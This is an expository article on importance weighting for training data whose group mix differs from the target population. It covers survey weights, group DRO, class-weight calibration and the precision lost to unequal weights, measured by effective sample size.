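# Reweighting rare groups in training data: when it helps and what it costs in variance

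## What weighting a training set means

Importance weighting is a way to train a model on data whose mix of cases differs from the mix the model will be used on. Each training example has a weight, and the training procedure multiplies the example's error by that weight before adding up the errors. Kinds of case that are scarcer in the training data than in use get weights above one, and kinds that are more common get weights below one. Survey statisticians have weighted samples on this principle since the 1940s. In machine learning, the method comes from importance sampling, a technique from the early 1950s for estimating an average under one distribution using samples from another, as Kimura and Hino explain in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024).

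The mix of cases in a training set can differ from the target population, meaning the mix on which the model should perform well. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) gives the example of a health-risk model trained on records from academic medical centres, where a minority group makes up 10% of patients, but meant for a region where it makes up 30%. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) deliberately recruits a larger share of older adults and members of minority groups than the population contains, because it needs enough of them to describe those groups precisely. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (Oh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that a raw count of NHANES participants therefore overstates how common disease is.

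### Training as minimising an average

A model is a rule with adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss function scores how wrong each prediction is, with zero for a perfect one. Training searches for the parameters that minimise the average loss over the training examples. This is empirical risk minimisation, called "unweighted training" here because every example counts once. It is justified when the training examples are independent draws from the population the model will serve, because the average loss of any given model on such a sample is then an unbiased estimate of its average loss in that population. This justification no longer holds when the examples come from a different population.

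A made-up example will serve from here on. A training set holds 10,000 examples, of which 200, or 2%, come from a rare group. In the target population that group makes up half of all cases. The quantity that unweighted training minimises is

average loss = 0.98 × (average loss on common cases) + 0.02 × (average loss on rare cases).

A parameter change that raises the loss on common cases by 0.01 lowers the average training loss only if it cuts the loss on rare cases by more than 0.49. In the target population, the same change would lower the average loss if it cut the loss on rare cases by more than 0.01.

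How much weighting matters depends on whether the model has to compromise between the groups. Suppose it can only predict a single number for everyone, the true values average 0 in the common group and 1 in the rare one, and the loss is squared error. Unweighted training settles near 0.02, while the best single number for the target population is 0.5. A more flexible model that can tell the groups apart may fit both, with less compromise or none. It is worth checking for this before applying weights.

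The usual summary figures can hide the problem. If a model errs on 5% of common cases and 30% of rare ones, its error rate is 5.5% on the training mix and 17.5% on the target population. The 12-point difference is the change in the rare group's share (0.48) times the gap between the two groups' error rates (25 points). *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) gives a general version of this calculation for any number of groups. The effect depends on how far the shares move, how much the group losses differ, and whether the shares move towards the groups with higher losses. If the model did equally well on both groups, the change of mix would not affect its overall error rate.

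### Bias and variance

A training set is one of many that the same process could have produced. Collecting 10,000 examples repeatedly by that process, and training a new model each time, would give different results. Bias is the distance between the average of those results and the desired value, and variance measures how widely the results scatter around their average. For a single estimated number, the expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so either can make an estimate poor.

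In the single-number model, unweighted training has a bias of 0.48, because its results centre on 0.02 and the correct value for the target population is 0.5. Its variance is small, since all 10,000 examples contribute equally. Collecting a million examples in the same proportions would reduce the variance further but leave the bias unchanged.

### The identity behind importance weights

Weighting removes this bias by a short piece of algebra. Write p(z) for the frequency of a case z in training, q(z) for its frequency in the target population, and L(z) for the loss of some fixed model on it. Define the importance weight as the ratio of the two frequencies, w(z) = q(z) / p(z). The expected weighted loss over training data is a sum over all possible cases, in which p(z) cancels:

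Σ p(z) · w(z) · L(z) = Σ p(z) · [q(z) / p(z)] · L(z) = Σ q(z) · L(z).

The right-hand side is the unweighted average loss over the target population. For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum and the argument is the same.

If cases within each group have the same distribution in training and in use, the ratio q(z) / p(z) can be computed without knowing the frequency of every possible case. The frequency of a case is its group's share times its frequency within the group. The within-group frequency cancels, so the weight is the group's share in use divided by its share in training. In the running example, each rare case gets the weight 0.5 / 0.02 = 25, and each common one gets 0.5 / 0.98, or about 0.51. The 200 rare cases then carry a total weight of 5,000, as do the 9,800 common ones.

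The error rates above provide a check on the weighting. A sample with exactly the expected number of mistakes has 60 among the rare examples and 490 among the common ones. Their weighted total is 60 × 25 + 490 × 0.51, or 1,750. Dividing by 10,000 gives 17.5%, the error rate in the target population.

Full weighting trains with these ratios unchanged, so it minimises the weighted average loss instead of the plain average. As the training set grows without limit, the parameters that full weighting selects approach the best available for the target population (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, 2024).

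The identity requires that every case that can occur in the target population can also occur in training. Where p(z) is zero and q(z) is not, the ratio is undefined, and no weight can add the missing case to the sum. If the 200 rare examples all came from adults while the target population included children, a weight of 25 would make the adults count for more but still leave out the children.

Weights can be used in evaluating a model as well as in training it, and Oh and colleagues did both with NHANES data from 2021 to 2023. They trained two versions of a diabetes classifier, one with the survey's weights in the loss and one without. They then measured the chance that each version ranks a random person with diabetes above a random person without it. When every participant counted equally, both versions scored 0.782. With the survey's weights in the evaluation, the unweighted version scored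 0.809 and the weighted version 0.830. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that weighted training produced the better classifier, and Oh and colleagues do not present it as evidence of that. The experiment does illustrate that a score on the sample and a score for the population estimate different quantities, even when the model and the data are the same.

### The same idea in survey sampling

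Survey statisticians derive the same weights from each population member's probability of entering the sample. In 1952 Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson proposed weighting each sampled unit by the inverse of that probability, so someone with a 1 in 50 chance of selection stands for 50 people.

The proof is short. A member of the population with selection probability π adds its value divided by π to the total if it enters the sample, and adds nothing otherwise. Its expected contribution is π × (value / π), which is its value. Summing over the population gives the true total. De Waal and Scholtus (2023), in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, remark that the insight may look surprisingly simple in hindsight. It mattered because, together with a 1943 result by Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz for samples in which a unit can appear more than once, it showed that estimates can be unbiased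 even when chances of selection are unequal, provided the chances are known and none is zero. Statisticians could then deliberately design samples with unequal chances.

These weights are importance weights. Suppose the target population in the running example has a million cases, 500,000 from each group, and the training set is a sample from it. A rare case had a 200 in 500,000 chance of being selected, so each rare example stands for 2,500 cases. A common case had a 9,800 in 500,000 chance, so each common example stands for about 51. The sample contains one in every hundred cases overall, and dividing both figures by 100 gives the same weights as before, 25 and 0.51. In general, a case's importance weight is the overall selection rate divided by that case's probability of selection.

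Clémençon, Bertail and Papa (2016), in *Learning from Survey Training Samples*, applied the estimator to training classifiers. They divide the loss on each example by its inclusion probability and minimise the sum, which they call the Horvitz-Thompson risk. For any given classifier, this is an unbiased estimate of the average loss over the whole population.

The point about groups with different losses has a counterpart in the survey literature. Haziza and Beaumont (2017), in *Construction of Weights in Surveys*, give a formula for the bias of an unweighted estimate from a fixed-size sample. The bias is proportional to the correlation between the quantity of interest and the probability of selection. When the two are uncorrelated, there is no bias for the weights to correct, and the weighted estimate may be much less stable than the unweighted one.

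A statistical office that draws its own sample knows the selection probabilities because it set them. Someone who trains a model on hospital records or web pages seldom knows them, much like a pollster using an online panel of volunteers. If the panel has too many men compared with the national totals, the pollster can give the men less weight. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) explains that these weights only approximate those of a designed sample, because the pollster has to estimate the chances of inclusion. Even a designed sample can miss people. Haziza and Beaumont observe that surveys often break the requirement that everyone has some chance of selection, a problem called under-coverage.

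### Three ways in which training and use can differ

The weights of 25 and 0.51 are correct for one of the several kinds of mismatch that researchers distinguish. The examples of covariate and label shift below come from Amos Storkey's chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues.

In subpopulation shift, the groups' shares differ between the training set and the target population, but the distribution of inputs and correct answers within each group stays the same. Each example's weight is its group's share of the target population divided by that group's share of the training set.

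Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and answer stays the same. For example, a public smoking ban changes how much people smoke but not the cancer risk associated with a given smoking habit. The weight of a training example is the frequency of its input in the target population divided by the frequency of that input in the training data.

Under label shift, the frequency of each label changes, but the inputs that go with a given label stay the same. For example, spam may become a larger share of email while spam messages read as they did before. The weight for each example is its label's frequency in the target population divided by that label's frequency in the training data.

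An example in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) shows why the choice of groups matters. A classifier learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels in desert, so it may come to rely on the background. Suppose that photographs of cows on sand are rare in training but common in use. Weights based only on the animal would treat all cows alike, leaving cows on sand as scarce among cows as before. Weights based on both animal and background can raise the share of cows on sand specifically.

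### One sample instead of many

The identity gives the expected value of a weighted average over all the training sets that might have been drawn. It does not show how far the average from any one training set may be from that value, which matters because a model is trained on only one of them.

The statistician Debabrata Basu illustrated the difference in 1971 with an example about a circus, which Haziza and Beaumont call famous. The owner wants to know the total weight of 50 elephants but plans to weigh only one. His statistician gives Sambo, an elephant of average size, a 99% chance of selection, and each of the other 49 a chance of 1 in 4,900. Sambo is selected, as expected. The sensible estimate is 50 times Sambo's weight, but the Horvitz-Thompson rule multiplies Sambo's weight by 100/99, so the estimate for the whole herd is barely more than the weight of one elephant. If the largest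 elephant had been selected, the rule would have multiplied its weight by 4,900. The estimator is unbiased, but no possible selection would have given the owner a usable answer.

The same thing happens, less severely, in the running example. The expected number of mistakes among the 200 rare examples is 60, but chance will often make it 53 or 67. At a weight of 25, each mistake moves the estimated error rate by a quarter of a percentage point, so seven more or fewer move it by 1.75 points. Unweighted, they would move it by 0.07. Training is sensitive in the same way. In the single-number model, full weighting correctly centres the result on 0.5, but half of that result is now the average of only 200 values. Takafumi Kanamori and Hidetoshi Shimodaira reach the same conclusion for covariate shift in their chapter of the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues: the weights cancel the bias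 as the sample grows, but at realistic sample sizes they tend to leave more variance than unweighted training would. Statisticians express this loss of precision as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. With weights of 25 and 0.51, it is far below 10,000.

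## Choosing the population the model should serve

The weight of 25 in the running example is based on the assumption that the rare group makes up half of the target population. If its share were 10%, the weight would be 5. The training data can't show which share is right, so whoever trains the model has to choose the target population before calculating the weights.

Practitioners usually aim for good average performance on the mix of groups they expect in use, equal weight for every group, the best possible result for the worst-served group, or an outcome unrelated to group membership.

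### The mix expected in use

If the groups' shares in use are known, each group's weight is its share in use divided by its share in training, the ratio from the previous section. The share in use is the less reliable of the two. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, treat patients who had the same combination of medical tests as a group. The groups' shares depend on which tests doctors ordered during data collection, and they can change as clinical practice changes.

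Under label shift, black box shift estimation, which Kimura and Hino describe, can estimate the new mix without labels for any new cases. It needs a classifier, its error rates on labelled data and its predictions on unlabelled new cases. Suppose the classifier flags 80% of positive cases and 10% of negative ones, and flags 45% of the new cases overall. If s is the share of positives among the new cases, then 0.8s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.45, so s is 0.5. If positives made up 2% of the training data, their weight is 0.5/0.02 = 25. An error of one percentage point in the 45% would change s by about 1.4 points. With a poor classifier that flagged 50% of positives and 45% of negatives, the same error would change s by 20 points.

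### Equal shares for every group

Without a known mix, a common default is to give every group the same total weight. For G groups, with p_g as the share of group g in training, the weight is

w_g = 1 / (G × p_g).

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses the weight 1/p_g, where p_g is the group's share of the training data. Dividing these weights by the number of groups leads to the same model, because multiplying every weight by a constant does not change which parameters minimise the loss. For two groups that make up 2% and 98% of the data, the divided weights are 25 and 0.51.

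With equal shares, each group's weight depends on the choice of groups. Splitting the 9,800 common examples into two groups of 4,900 lowers the rare group's target share from a half to a third and its weight from 25 to 16.7, although nothing about the model's use has changed. Equal shares are therefore hard to defend without a reason for that particular grouping.

An average that weights groups equally can also look acceptable while one group does badly. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* includes a simulation with two majority and two minority groups, using TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data. When the majority groups made up 90% of the training data, accuracy averaged about 66% across the four groups but was about 31% in the worst group.

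### The best result for the worst group

The worst-group goal is to find the parameters that make the largest group loss as small as possible:

minimise, over parameters θ, the maximum over groups g of L_g(θ),

where L_g is the average loss in group g. The overall loss on any mix of the groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. This makes the goal attractive to someone who expects the mix to change but cannot predict how.

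Sagawa and colleagues introduced a practical algorithm for this goal, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). It adjusts the target shares during training. In the form that Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, set out, the steps are:

1. Start with a share q_g for each group, usually equal.
2. Compute each group's current average loss L_g on a batch of examples.
3. Multiply each q_g by exp(η × L_g), where η is a small step size.
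4. Divide the shares by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
5. Change the model's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the sum of q_g × L_g, and return to step 2.

Suppose the common group has a loss of 0.2, the rare group has a loss of 1.0, and the step size η is 0.1. One update raises the rare group's share from 0.50 to 0.52. If the losses stayed the same, the share would reach 0.69 after ten updates and 0.98 after fifty. Normally the rare group's loss falls as training concentrates on it, and the shares stop changing if the two losses become equal. The weight per example is q_g / p_g, the group's share divided by its fraction of the data. If the rare group makes up 2% of the data, a share of 0.69 gives each rare example a weight of 34.5. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the highest loss at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings.

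Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, ordinary training with suitable fixed weights can solve the worst-group problem. This would be simpler, but finding the weights requires solving that problem anyway. For other losses, including those of neural networks, such weights may not exist. In their counterexample with two data points, the best achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but training with any fixed weights results in 1.0.

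Group DRO also assumes that group losses are comparable. In the model that predicts a single number c for everyone, the true values average 0 in the common group and 1 in the rare one. If the values have the same variance in both groups, the worst-group solution is c = 0.5. If the variance is 0.6 higher in the rare group, the expected losses, leaving out the variance that both groups share, are c² for the common group and (1 − c)² + 0.6 for the rare one. The solution is then c = 0.8, where the two losses are equal. The extra loss comes from noise that no prediction can remove, yet it moves the solution towards the rare group's average. With an extra variance of 1 or more, the solution is c = 1 and the common group has no influence on it.

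Bartelds and colleagues found that group DRO gave Spanish a large weight in multilingual speech recognition, although Spanish was among the languages the model transcribed best. It got this weight because it had many long recordings, for which the usual training loss tends to be higher.

One remedy, which Agarwal and Zhang (2022) proposed in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, is to compare excess losses. The objective becomes

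minimise, over θ, the maximum over g of [L_g(θ) − L*_g],

where L*_g is the lowest loss the model could achieve on group g. In the single-number example this gives 0.5 however noisy the rare group is. Someone still has to estimate L*_g. Konti and colleagues do this with nested cross-validation: they train models on each group alone, choose the type of model in an inner round of tests, and measure its loss on patients who played no part in the training or the choice. They then lower the estimate by a margin for sampling error, since an estimate that is too high would hide part of a group's shortfall. The margin is wider for smaller groups, so this remedy is least precise for the rare groups that usually motivate it.

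Bartelds and colleagues considered L*_g too difficult to estimate for speech, so they changed step 3 instead. They divided the exponent by q_g plus a constant, which makes a group's share grow more slowly when it is already large. Combined with batches of similar total duration, this change lowered the error rate of the worst-served language in all five sets of languages they tested, by up to 47.1%.

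Even with comparable losses, a rare group's measured loss is noisy. Large neural networks may also fit every training example, which leaves little difference between groups' training losses for group DRO to use. Sagawa and colleagues partly allow for overfitting by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant they tune. This adds 0.071C for a group of 200 examples and 0.010C for a group of 9,800.

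### Independence of group and outcome

Another widely used scheme, from Kamiran and Calders, comes from research on fairness. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, examined its side effects. The weight of an example from group s with outcome c is

w(s, c) = P(s) × P(c) / P(s, c).

Each example's weight is how often its combination of group and outcome would occur if the two were unrelated, divided by how often it does occur in training. The weighting preserves the groups' sizes and the outcome's overall frequency, but makes the outcome equally common in every group. This target may make sense for loan approvals if past lenders turned down qualified applicants from one group, but if the outcome is a disease that is more common in one group, the target is a population that does not exist.

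Ionescu and colleagues simulated data with known, accurate outcomes to measure the consequences. They ran each of six set-ups 3,000 times, varying the groups' relative sizes and the outcome's prevalence in each group, which ranged from 7% to 14%. Each dataset had 10,000 people, 7,000 for training and the rest for testing. In one set-up, the minority made up 20% of the data and had a prevalence of 13.5%, against 10% in the majority, so the overall prevalence was 10.7%. The formula gives minority cases a weight of 0.79 and minority non-cases a weight of 1.03.

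For logistic regression, a standard model that adds up weighted inputs to predict log-odds, the effect is easy to derive. The log-odds of a probability p are ln[p / (1 − p)]. In large samples, with group membership among the inputs, the weights shift every prediction for a group by

log-odds of the overall prevalence − log-odds of the group's prevalence.

For the minority, the shift is −2.12 − (−1.86), or −0.26. A member whose true risk is 55% gets a prediction of 48%, below the 50% threshold that Ionescu and colleagues used for a positive prediction. The shift is larger for small groups because the overall prevalence is close to the larger group's.

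The share of the minority's true cases that the model missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The gap between the groups' miss rates shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, which looks like an improvement in fairness. But the majority's miss rate fell by only about 2 points, and 74% of the narrowing came from the minority's rate getting worse. The cost was smaller when the higher-prevalence group was larger:

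| Size of the higher-prevalence group | Shift in its log-odds | Rise in its miss rate (points) | Part of the narrower gap due to this rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the data | −0.26 | 6.1 | 74% |
| 50% | −0.16 to −0.18 | 3.6 to 5.3 | 42% |
| 80% | −0.07 | 2.0 | 15% |

Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points in every set-up, so someone checking only that figure would have missed the effect. The rise for a higher-prevalence minority appeared with all six types of classifier and ranged from 3.9 to 6.2 points. With a decision tree, weighting created a 4.3-point gap between the groups' miss rates, which had been almost equal. The shift comes from the target itself, so it would remain with unlimited training data.

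The same weights helped a minority with lower prevalence, whose miss rate fell by 11.2 points. They may also help where records are incomplete. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, for which women from racial and ethnic minorities are less likely to be screened. The recorded prevalence among these women may then be too low, and weights that raise their predicted risk could correct part of the error. The simulation used accurate labels, so it cannot measure how often this happens. Anyone choosing these weights therefore needs to know whether a difference in prevalence is real or an artefact of recording.

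Ionescu and colleagues suggest setting a separate decision threshold for each group if the aim is to equalise miss rates, though they did not test this. *Equity-Directed Bootstrapping (2021)* points out that, for logistic regression, moving a group's threshold has the same effect on decisions as shifting its log-odds. The advantage of moving thresholds is that the predicted probabilities stay the same.

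### Weighting by outcome and predicted probabilities

Kamiran and Calders' weights depend on the outcome, so they change predicted probabilities. Class weights, which depend only on the outcome, can change these probabilities much more. Practitioners often use class weights when one outcome is rare, typically to make the two outcomes count equally.

Consider all the cases that look identical to the model, and suppose a fraction p of them are positive. If each positive counts w times as much as a negative, the positives have a total weight of wp and the negatives 1 − p. A model that fits the weighted data will predict

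q = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

The odds are w times too high, which adds ln w to the log-odds (Goto, 2026, *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers*). Weights that depend only on the model's inputs do not have this effect in a sufficiently flexible model, because cases with identical inputs get the same weight, so the fraction of positives among them doesn't change.

Suppose the rare group in the running example consists of the positive cases, so each positive case has 49 times the weight of a negative one. A person with a true risk of 10% then gets a prediction of 4.9 / (4.9 + 0.9), or 84%. That would be correct in a population where half of all cases were positive, but it is far too high if the model will serve a population with the original 2%.

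The correction is to subtract ln w from the intercept, the constant term in the model's log-odds. Here w is 49, so ln w is 3.89. The prediction of 84% has log-odds of 1.69, and subtracting 3.89 gives −2.20, which is a probability of 10%.

*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification (2026)* found in an experiment with logistic regression that class weights mainly moved the intercept and hardly changed how the model combined its inputs. The weighted model therefore ranks people in almost the same order as the unweighted one, but more of them cross the 50% threshold. Lowering the unweighted model's threshold to 1/(1 + w), or 2% in this example, would have about the same effect. A lower threshold can also account for unequal costs, such as a missed case being 49 times as costly as a false alarm. *Misaligned by Design (2025)* notes that one trained model can serve different sets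 of costs this way.

Recent results from medicine mostly favour leaving the proportion of cases in the training data unchanged. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained risk models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, after balancing the outcomes by duplicating cases, discarding non-cases, or creating synthetic cases (SMOTE). None of these methods consistently improved the models' ability to rank patients by risk. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, worsened by 0.029 to 0.080 depending on the method.

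Andersen and colleagues duplicated cases rather than weighting them, but the two methods have nearly the same effect on logistic regression. One of their datasets, on coronary artery disease, can be used to check the formula. Cases made up 11.1% of it, so balancing the classes corresponds to a weight of 8.0 and should raise the log-odds by 2.08. The intercept correction the model needed went from 0.05 to −2.08, almost exactly the predicted change. The model's ranking score stayed at 0.76, while its Brier score worsened from 0.089 to 0.201.

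Class weights did much less damage in a study of tree-based models. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies on five datasets. The gap was 0.052 without any balancing, 0.058 with class weights and 0.186 after discarding common cases. Liu attributes the harm to altering the training data rather than to rebalancing itself, but the coronary result suggests that this does not hold for logistic regression. Class weights probably did little harm here partly because Liu's random forests grew each tree until its final branches were nearly pure, and a branch containing only positive training cases predicts 100% whatever their weight.

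The intercept correction works well when the model has shifted by the expected amount. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a study of coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease, reports a model that predicted about 18 times too many cases after oversampling. Adjusting only the intercept made the predicted total match the observed one and reduced the Brier score from 0.201 to 0.022.

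*Minding non-collapsibility of odds ratios when recalibrating risk prediction models (2021)* shows that if w is unknown, estimating the correction by comparing average predicted risk with average observed risk corrects too little. In its example, half the people have a true risk of 1/10 and a prediction of 1/7, while the other half have a true risk of 1/2 and a prediction of 3/5. Multiplying everyone's predicted odds by 0.667 would make all the predictions right, but comparing the averages gives a factor of 0.725.

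Boosted trees, which build a prediction from many small steps, may not shift by ln w. Goto trained them to rank 24 bank products for each customer, with weights from 78 to more than 8 million. The weights reduced a ranking score from 0.808 to 0.117, and the theoretical shift explained only 23% of the drop. Many predictions had reached exactly 100%, where no formula could recover their order. If a cap limits the size of each step, the model may shift by less than ln w, so subtracting ln w overcorrects. Goto restored the score to 0.784 by fitting a separate curve for each product from predicted to observed frequencies on held-out data. Such recalibration also suits SMOTE. Liu found that the formula fails for SMOTE because the synthetic cases change what a typical positive case looks like.

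## Measuring how much precision the weights cost

The target population determines the weights, and the weights alone give a first estimate of how much noise they will add. The survey statistician Leslie Kish published the standard formula for effective sample size in 1965.

### Deriving the effective sample size

Take n examples with values yᵢ and weights wᵢ, so that the weighted mean is Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ. Treat the weights as fixed, and suppose that the values are independent and all have the same variance, σ². Multiplying a value by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, and the variances of independent values add up. The variance of the weighted mean is therefore

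σ² × Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)².

The plain mean of m such values has variance σ² / m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

With equal weights this is n, and with unequal ones it is always smaller. Multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't change it.

The design effect is n / n_eff, the factor by which the variance grows. The average of the squared weights equals the square of their average plus their variance, so

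design effect = n × Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)² = 1 + (variance of the weights) / (average weight)² = 1 + CV².

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average.

In the running example, where the rare group makes up half of the target population, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares add up to 200 × 25² + 9,800 × 0.5102², or about 127,551. The effective sample size is 10,000² / 127,551, or about 784, and the design effect is 12.8. The standard error is therefore √12.8, or about 3.6, times what 10,000 equally weighted examples would give. If the rare group's target share were 20%, the weights would be 10 and 0.82, and the effective sample size would be about 3,769.

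The calculation needs no outcomes and no trained model. In the R statistics software, the function *calculate_deff* takes a list of weights and returns the design effect, the effective sample size and a margin of error. Thomas, Denault and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World*, apply the same formula to large medical registries that differ from the population of interest. They train a classifier to distinguish registry records from a small representative sample, then convert its output into weights. If few registry records resemble the representative sample, a few large weights dominate and the effective sample size is small, even if the registry is large.

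### Why the rare group's size sets the limit

With two groups, the formula has a form that is easier to read. Let p be the rare group's share of the target population, n₁ the number of rare examples and n₀ the number of common ones. Each rare example carries a fraction p / n₁ of the total weight, and each common example carries (1 − p) / n₀. Squaring these fractions and adding them over all examples gives

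n_eff = 1 / [p² / n₁ + (1 − p)² / n₀].

For a target share of 50%, the rare group's term is 0.25 / 200, or 0.00125, and the common group's is 0.25 / 9,800, or about 0.00003, so the rare group accounts for 98% of the variance. Collecting a hundred times as many common examples would raise the effective sample size only from 784 to just under 800. Doubling the rare examples to 400 would raise it to 1,537.

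However many common examples there are, the effective sample size cannot exceed n₁ / p². Because p is squared, the choice of target matters a great deal:

| Rare group's target share | Weight of a rare example | Effective sample size | Design effect | Upper limit, n₁ / p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (as in training) | 1 | 10,000 | 1.0 | 500,000 |
| 10% | 5 | 7,538 | 1.3 | 20,000 |
| 20% | 10 | 3,769 | 2.7 | 5,000 |
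| 50% | 25 | 784 | 12.8 | 800 |
| 100% | 50 | 200 | 50.0 | 200 |

A weight of 5 reduces the effective sample size by about a quarter, and a weight of 25 reduces it by more than nine tenths. Someone who gives groups equal shares without knowing that they will be equally common in use may therefore lose a lot of precision to meet a target that nobody needs.

### One respondent in a 2016 poll

A 2016 US presidential poll showed how a single large weight can affect an estimate. The USC Dornsife/Los Angeles Times "Daybreak" poll had a panel of about 3,000 people and published weighted averages of the previous week's responses, according to USC Dornsife's *Understanding America Study*. The pollsters weighted the panel to match the population on large groups, such as men and women, and also on small ones, such as young minority voters.

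One panellist was a 19-year-old black man from Illinois who supported Donald Trump. Nate Cohn of the New York Times reported that in some weeks this man had 30 times the weight of the average respondent and 300 times that of the least-weighted one. FlowingData's *How one man shifts national polls* (2016) quotes Cohn as saying that the man could improve Trump's margin by a point and was enough on his own to put Trump's support among black voters in double digits. Cohn added that Hillary Clinton had recently taken the lead in the poll because the man was not in that week's sample.

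The Los Angeles Times, the newspaper behind the poll, replied a day later in *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn't distorting the polling averages*. It put his effect on Trump's support at "often less than a point" and pointed to another young black man with a large weight, who backed Clinton and moved the result toward her when he took part.

The two accounts are compatible. If all 3,000 panellists answered, a person with 30 times the average weight would carry 1% of the total. Suppose the candidates were tied at 44% without him. Adding him would put Trump at 44.56% and Clinton at 43.56%, raising Trump's support by about half a point and his margin by a full point. But if black respondents carried 12% of the total weight, he would account for a twelfth of that, enough to raise Trump's support among black respondents by about 8 points.

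By Kish's formula, his weight alone would reduce the effective sample size from 3,000 to about 2,340, even if the other 2,999 people all had equal weights. The actual loss of precision would have been greater because the other weights varied too.

The poll's director, Arie Kapteyn, defended the decision not to trim (cap) the largest weights. *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting* (Gelman, 2016) reproduces his comments. Kapteyn argued that untrimmed weights gave an unbiased, though possibly noisier, estimate for the whole population. He added that leaving the man out would move the popular-vote estimate by less than one percent, and that the published confidence intervals already widened when the man took part. The interval for black voters was about 30 points wide, so readers had no good reason to treat swings in that group's line as changes of opinion.

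Gelman, a statistician, disputes the claim that the estimate was unbiased. Weighting can make young black men count for the right share of the electorate, but it cannot make the few who joined the panel typical of the rest. Gelman also notes that wider intervals do not address one of Cohn's complaints, that the poll consistently favoured the Republican candidate and did not just fluctuate.

The man probably explains little of that consistent difference. The pollsters also weighted respondents by how they said they had voted in 2012. When the Los Angeles Times removed that adjustment, the result generally shifted by one to two points, and a Trump lead became a Clinton lead in three of the poll's first 14 weeks. The Princeton Election Consortium's *The Virtues of the L.A. Times Poll* reports that Ernie Tedeschi reweighted the responses using census demographics and got results closer to the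 polling averages. StatsChat's *Weighting surveys* (2016) similarly concluded that the original story exaggerated the man's effect on polling averages but illustrated the problem well.

### The same quantity in learning theory

Kish's derivation is about a single mean, whereas training compares the average losses of many possible models. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, calculated how far a model's weighted training loss can fall short of its true loss in the target population. For one fixed model, with losses between 0 and 1 and known weights, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

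target loss ≤ weighted training loss + √(2 × d₂ × ln(1/δ) / n) + 2M × ln(1/δ) / (3n).

M is the largest possible weight, and d₂ is the second moment of the weights, the expected value of w² over the training distribution. The last term shrinks in proportion to 1/n and soon becomes minor, so the error in large samples depends mainly on d₂.

Importance weights have an expected value of 1, so their variance is d₂ − 1 and Kish's 1 + CV² equals d₂. In large samples, the design effect approaches d₂ and the effective sample size, n_eff, approaches n / d₂. The main term of the bound can then be written as √(2 ln(1/δ) / n_eff), which the same theorem also gives for n_eff unweighted examples from the target population.

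In the running example, d₂ is 12.8. For a 95% guarantee, the main term is 8.7 percentage points and the last term adds 0.5. With 10,000 examples drawn from the target population, the main term would be 2.4 points. A simpler bound that uses only the largest weight gives a margin of about 34 points, because it allows for any example having a weight of 25, although only one in fifty does.

The margin grows when training can choose among models, because the chosen model may have the lowest weighted loss by chance. For a finite set of models, Cortes and colleagues add the logarithm of the number of models to ln(1/δ). With a thousand candidates, the main term in the running example rises from 8.7 points to 15.9. These are worst-case guarantees, and typical errors are much smaller.

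Cortes and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the error. Suppose the candidates include a model that is wrong on every case. Its true loss is 1, but its weighted training loss is the average weight in the sample, which varies by chance. Under mild conditions, there is a small fixed probability that some candidate's weighted loss differs from its true loss by at least √((d₂ − 1) / (4n)), or 1.7 points in the running example. A sharper proof therefore could not remove the dependence on the variance of the weights.

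The largest weight is an especially poor guide when inputs are continuous. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and averages only 0.05 apart. The ratio between them grows without limit far from the centre, so there is no largest weight. But extreme weights almost never occur under either curve, so d₂ is only 1.0025. For two bell curves of equal width whose averages are s standard deviations apart, d₂ equals exp(s²). That is 2.7 for a shift of one standard deviation and 55 for a shift of two. With a shift of two, 10,000 weighted examples give about as much precision as 180 unweighted ones.

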